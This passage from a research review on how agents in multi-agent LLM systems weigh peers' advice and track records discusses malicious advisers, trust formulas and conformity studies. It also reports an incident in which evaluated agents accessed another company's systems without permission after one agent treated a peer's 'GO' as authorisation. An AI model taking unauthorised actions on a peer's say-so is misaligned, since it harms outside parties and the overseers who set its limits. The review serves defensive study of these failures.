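The harness also depends on accurate ratings. In the October version's Sokoban tests, models rated malicious moves less negatively than malicious choices in the other tasks, and the warning protected them better than the harness did. The harness also used more tokens per action, as expected from its separate calls. But it leaves a written rating for each recommendation, so a developer can see why an agent accepted or rejected it.

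### Honest mistakes by a trusted adviser

The malicious advisers knew the right answer and argued against it. An honest colleague is wrong less often, but once it has earned trust, its mistakes are harder for this harness to stop.

Suppose a long run of good advice has raised the trust score to 0.95, and the agent's ability weight is 0.7. The adviser now recommends a bad listing, and the model rates it −0.9. The new probability *P* is 0.5, so trust falls to

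0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.95) = 0.75.

This is still above 0.7, so the agent buys the bad listing right after rating it as almost certainly wrong. The rating affects the decision only through the adviser's reputation. A developer could fix this with a separate rule that blocks any action with a very low rating, whoever recommended it. How much weight to give a sender's past record is a different problem, and training may solve it better than a fixed formula.

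Separate contexts also don't help with an honest mistake that the agent's own model shares, because the rating and the independent choice may both repeat it.

The method suits decisions in which the agent has a short list of options and can evaluate them itself. It would have helped little with the false figure for Boeing's costs, which a model can't check without the accounts. An agent that relies on others because it can't do the task alone has a low ability weight. At a weight of 0.2, the harness gave almost no protection, and the agent succeeded in only 1.4% of attempts with a malicious adviser across the three tasks.

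### Trusting a fact and accepting a permission

A message can also contain an instruction or an approval, which calls for a different kind of trust. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a July 2026 security evaluation gained access to another company's systems without permission. One agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused. When another agent posted "GO", the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents refused to take part.

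The agent that posted "GO" might have been right about every technical fact without having the authority to approve the action. A receiver can believe a factual claim on evidence that it is true or that the sender is usually right, but to accept a permission it needs evidence that whoever gives it is entitled to. A good record of accuracy doesn't show that the sender has authority. Authority doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a manager who is entitled to approve a payment may still be wrong about the amount.

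The harness rates actions by how likely they are to achieve the goal and isn't built to check whether they are authorised. An unauthorised shortcut could therefore receive a high rating and even increase trust in the agent that suggested it.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, assigns authority by role. When one Claude agent directs others, they treat its instructions as they would those of a user or the business deploying them. The directing agent treats whatever the subagents send back, including any instructions, only as information. If a subagent reports that the finance director approved a payment, the directing agent has only a claim that the approval exists. It still needs to verify the approval, for example in a log that the subagent can't edit.

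In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that OpenAI believes its agents deferred to other agents partly because they were trained to work under a coordinating agent. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anderson warns that if this training makes an agent hold firmly to its own goal against its peers, the agent may also resist legitimate correction.

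An agent can limit that risk by requiring more proof for some instructions than for others. Anthropic wants Claude to be warier of an unverified message that would unlock new behaviour than of one that asks for more caution. Under the same rule, any agent in a pipeline could ask another to pause, but permission to continue would have to come from someone with the authority to give it.

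## Training agents to weigh peers by their record

Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness adjusts an adviser's trust score by a fixed formula. A model could instead learn from experience how much weight to give a peer's record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Context Learning* that models barely learn this from ordinary training, and they designed a method that teaches it.

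### What a reward for right answers teaches

The researchers started with two small open models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, and trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and gets a reward whenever its final answer is right. With each question, the model saw two peers' answers, along with their answers from five earlier rounds. One peer was right and the other wrong in every round, including the current one.

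A model that had learned to use the record could have scored 100% by copying the reliable peer. On Math500, a set of math problems, the trained Qwen model scored only 73.0% when the peers gave just their answers. The same model trained to work alone scored 64.9%.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the peers' behaviour at test time. In the swapped-peer test, the peer with the perfect record answers the current question incorrectly and the other peer answers it correctly, so a model that relies on the record should do very badly. In the all-wrong test, both peers are wrong. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on Math500, in per cent.

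| | Peers give answers only | Peers also give reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same peer right as before | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| Peers swapped | 62.2 | 81.1 |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4 | 48.7 |

Swapping the peers did little damage, so Qwen relied mostly on the current answers and little on who gave them. Even the drop of 10.8 points may be partly chance. The Math500 percentages are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests that the test had 37 questions and that Qwen got four fewer right after the swap. Llama did slightly better after the swap when the peers gave only answers.

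The result when every answer shown to Qwen was wrong is much worse, since Qwen could have solved most of these problems itself. Zhou and colleagues call this blind conformity. But during training, one of the two answers shown to the model was always right, so choosing between them was a sensible strategy. The poor result may reflect those training examples as much as any general tendency to conform.

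### Judging the peers before seeing their answers

Epistemic Context Learning makes the model judge its peers separately:

1. The model reads only the history and writes a profile of its peers. It can't see the current question or anyone's answer to it.
2. It ends the profile by naming the most trustworthy peer. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 for any other.
3. The software removes the history and gives the model its own profile, the current question and the peers' answers.
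4. The model answers, and a right answer earns a separate reward.

If the first step doesn't hide the current answers, the model can learn to guess the reliable peer's name from cues in the current round. Qwen did this when Zhou and colleagues added the reward for naming that peer to the original one-step version, and its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2%.

With two steps and a reward only for the final answer, accuracy was 75.7%. The peer-recognition reward raised it to 81.1%. When the peers also gave their reasoning, the method raised accuracy from 86.5% to 100%.

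Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder version with four peers, using MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One model wrote all four peers' arguments, defending the right answer for one peer and wrong answers for the other three. The table averages the accuracy of two newer small models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, over both benchmarks and over peers with and without reasoning.

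| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60.1% | 62.2% |
| Peers, no record | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Peers and a profile based on their record | 66.1% | 72.2% |

Without a record, the peers did not help. The profile added 6.4 points before any training, and training with the profile added another 6.1.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that their trained 4B model beat Qwen 3-30B, a model about eight times its size. On MMLU-Pro, with peers that gave reasoning, the 4B model scored 90.0% and the larger model scored 81.1%. But the larger model had no record of its peers to consult, and it scored 92.2% when given a profile. The 4B model had also scored 90.0% with a profile before training, so on that test the gain came from the two steps, not the rewards.

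The benefits were less consistent when the peers were four different models answering as well as they could. Gemini 3 Flash gained little from knowing which peer was best, probably because that peer was also Gemini 3 Flash.

### Marking past answers without an answer key

On MMLU-Pro, the trained 4B model named the reliable peer in 97–99% of cases and the 8B model in 82–87%. On GPQA, these rates dropped to 50–53% and 40–42%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. Three larger models that Zhou and colleagues hadn't trained named the reliable peer in 85–93% of GPQA cases.

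These rates fall on harder questions because the published histories show what each peer answered but not which answers were right, so the model has to grade the answers itself.

Weighing peers by their record can work even when the model's own knowledge is limited. Suppose one of two peers is always right and the other always wrong, and the model can tell which of two answers is right 70% of the time. If it judges five past rounds, with independent errors, and trusts the peer it judged right most often, it picks the reliable peer 84% of the time. It can then rely on that peer for a question it can't solve. But if the model is usually wrong about the questions in the history, a longer history makes it more likely to pick the unreliable peer.

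### What five rounds can prove

Even with an answer key, five rounds are a short record. Suppose a research agent was right in four of five past tasks and another was right in three. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate repeatedly, uses a standard formula to turn such counts into a trust score:

trust = (times right + 1) / (times right + times wrong + 2).

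This formula assumes that before any evidence, every level of reliability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It gives the agents scores of 5/7 (71%) and 4/7 (57%). Under the same assumption, there is a 27% chance that the agent with the lower score is more reliable.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends the Wilson lower bound as a more cautious figure for high-stakes decisions. This bound is the bottom of a 95% range for the agent's true reliability, and it is low when the record is short.

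| Record | Trust score | 95% range around the score | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right out of 5 | 57% | 22–88% | 23% |
| 4 right out of 5 | 71% | 36–96% | 38% |
| 5 right out of 5 | 86% | 54–100% | 57% |
| 35 right out of 35 | 97% | 90–100% | 90% |

An agent needs 35 right answers in a row before a cautious estimate of its reliability reaches 90%. Telling apart two agents whose true reliabilities are 80% and 60% takes nearly 30 rounds, at which point the better one is ahead about 95% of the time.

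Zhou and colleagues' models needed few rounds of history because the scripted peers were either always right or always wrong. The 4B model did almost as well with two rounds (87.8%) as with five (90.0%). Real peers with similar error rates would be much harder to rank.

### When the trusted peer makes a mistake

The swapped-peer test came out very differently once models wrote profiles. The trained 4B model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 90.0% to 65.6% when the peers also gave reasoning. Zhou and colleagues treat this drop as proof that the method works, because it shows the model now uses the record. The drop also shows how much harm a reliable peer's rare error can do.

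Gemini 3 Flash is the most striking case. It scored 90.0% on GPQA alone and 97.5% with a profile and the peers' answers, but only 35.0% when the trusted peer was wrong. If that peer errs on a share *e* of questions, and another peer is right each time, using the profile is better than working alone when

97.5 − 62.5*e* > 90, or *e* < 12%.

The trust formula still gives an agent that has been right five times out of five a 1/7 (14%) chance of being wrong next time. Five perfect rounds would therefore not justify as much deference as Gemini showed, although 40 questions are too few to determine the threshold precisely. GPT-5-mini deferred less, falling from 85.0% to 75.0% in the same test.

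Zhou and colleagues published no all-wrong results for the small models they trained with this method, but they ran the test on three larger, untrained models, and the profile made those models more vulnerable. They also tried giving each model its own independent reasoning as an extra input at the final step. The table averages the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA when peers gave only answers.

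| | One peer right | All peers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Peers, no record | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| Peers and a profile | 88.3% | 50.8% |
| Peers, a profile and the model's own reasoning | 90.8% | 66.7% |

The profile alone is better than no record only if the peers are all wrong at once less than about 19% of the time. Adding the model's own reasoning raises that threshold to about 73%. Like the vigilance harness, this addition keeps a judgement that the peers haven't influenced, but here the model can also weigh it against their answers. Zhou and colleagues think training should also include cases in which every peer is wrong.

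### Past agreement is not past accuracy

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, also gave models a history of their peers. Their benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz contest. The model first answers each question alone, then sees scripted peers that repeat or oppose that answer.

They trained five small Qwen and Llama models in several ways. The highest accuracy came from reinforcement learning with peers in the training examples, free-form reasoning and a reward only for the final answer. The models then scored 65.6% on average alone and 60.7% with peers. Song and colleagues measure robustness as the relative change:

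(60.7 − 65.6) / 65.6 = −7.5%.

They conclude that this training made the models less robust than the originals. By this measure, though, a model can become less robust while becoming more accurate both alone and with peers. This would be true of a model that scored 50% alone and 48% with peers before training, and these scores afterward.

The loss of robustness is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Song and colleagues describe the same setup's robustness as comparable to that of the original models. The later conference version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, reports that carefully configured reinforcement learning improved both accuracy and robustness in smaller models.

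Models in KAIROS lost more right answers than they gained, partly because two of the three kinds of peer argued for a wrong answer when the model was right, while only one gave the right answer when it was wrong. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that 49% of the debating models that began with a stable wrong answer had no correct peer. Those that had one switched to a right answer about 9 percentage points more often than models that began with a right answer switched to a wrong one. Qu and colleagues found the opposite, so whether models more often switch to right or wrong answers probably depends on the peers and the questions.

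KAIROS also defines trust in an unusual way, since a peer earns it by having agreed with the model in the past, whether or not the peer was right. Past agreement made models easier to mislead. When peers gave a plausible wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it before, but 54.0% if they always had.

An agent without an answer key can easily mistake agreement with itself for reliability. Suppose it is right 60% of the time and compares two colleagues' answers with its own. The first colleague is a copy that always gives the same answers, so it gets a perfect record. The second is right 80% of the time, independently of the agent, and agrees with it on at most 56% of questions. If the agent judged reliability by agreement, it would choose the copy, which can't correct any of the agent's mistakes.

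### Rewarding acceptance as well as resistance

In Qu and colleagues' tests, instructing models to reflect helped them keep right answers but made them accept fewer corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies on 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) and found the same trade-off with all but one of the remedies.

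The exception was asking the model to work through the problem first. Models then kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections, but only in subjects such as mathematics where they could derive the answer. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model needs new evidence, not new wording, to do better on both. A peer's record could be such evidence, though they didn't test it.

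*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist wrong arguments largely lost the ability to accept right ones, while models trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. It also helped teams that paired a strong model with a weaker one, whose results had depended on which model spoke first. After balanced training, they did well in either order.

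More recent work uses rewards to train related skills. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems alone and to judge between conflicting answers from its own attempts. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate program that chooses which peers' messages each model reads in the next round of a debate.

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) shows that reward training can make a model reject bad claims without rejecting good ones, at least when the flaw is visible in the claim itself. It compared four conditions on arguments with faults such as a hidden common cause. In the best condition, the model objected to the faulty argument in all 40 rated responses and wrongly refused only 1.1% of 281 sound claims. In another condition, it objected in 5% of the rated responses and refused 91% of the sound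 claims. A false figure from another agent usually has no visible flaw, so a model with this skill would still need a record of its peers' reliability.

### When the record no longer applies

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives each agent a separate trust score for each subject, so an agent with an excellent record in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine. This prevents the agent from gaining trust in medicine that it hasn't earned there, but it discards useful evidence when two subjects are similar.

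*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines a compromise in which evidence from one skill counts partly towards related ones. In its simulations, this worked best when agents were specialised and had short records. But it also lets an agent build a reputation on one skill and exploit it in another, which limits how much evidence should carry over.

Records also go out of date. The conflict-resolution system moves each score halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days if the agent does no new work. A score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after one idle month and 0.6 after two. But a company can replace the model behind a busy agent overnight, and gradual decay is too slow to account for that. The record should therefore include the model version, and a new version should start with much less trust.

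*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the useful peers change. Six agents answered questions that required facts from two passages. Two agents held those passages and the other four held irrelevant ones, but nobody told the agents who had what. After each exchange, a program compared the revised answer with the correct one and updated a record of which peers had been worth consulting.

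When the useful passages stayed with the same two agents, a saved record led agents to consult other holders of useful passages 4–5 percentage points more often. Final answers didn't clearly improve. Their word overlap with the correct answer, measured on a 100-point scale, changed by −1.3 points for one model and +0.2 for another, and neither change could be distinguished from zero. Agents shared only their answers, not their passages, so even an agent with useful passages could pass on little of the information in them.

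In another test, Chu and colleagues gave the useful passages to two agents that had previously held irrelevant ones. The saved record's effect on the answers was 1.4 points worse than when the roles stayed the same, but the uncertainty ranged from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better. The experiment was too small to show whether an outdated record does more harm than having no record.
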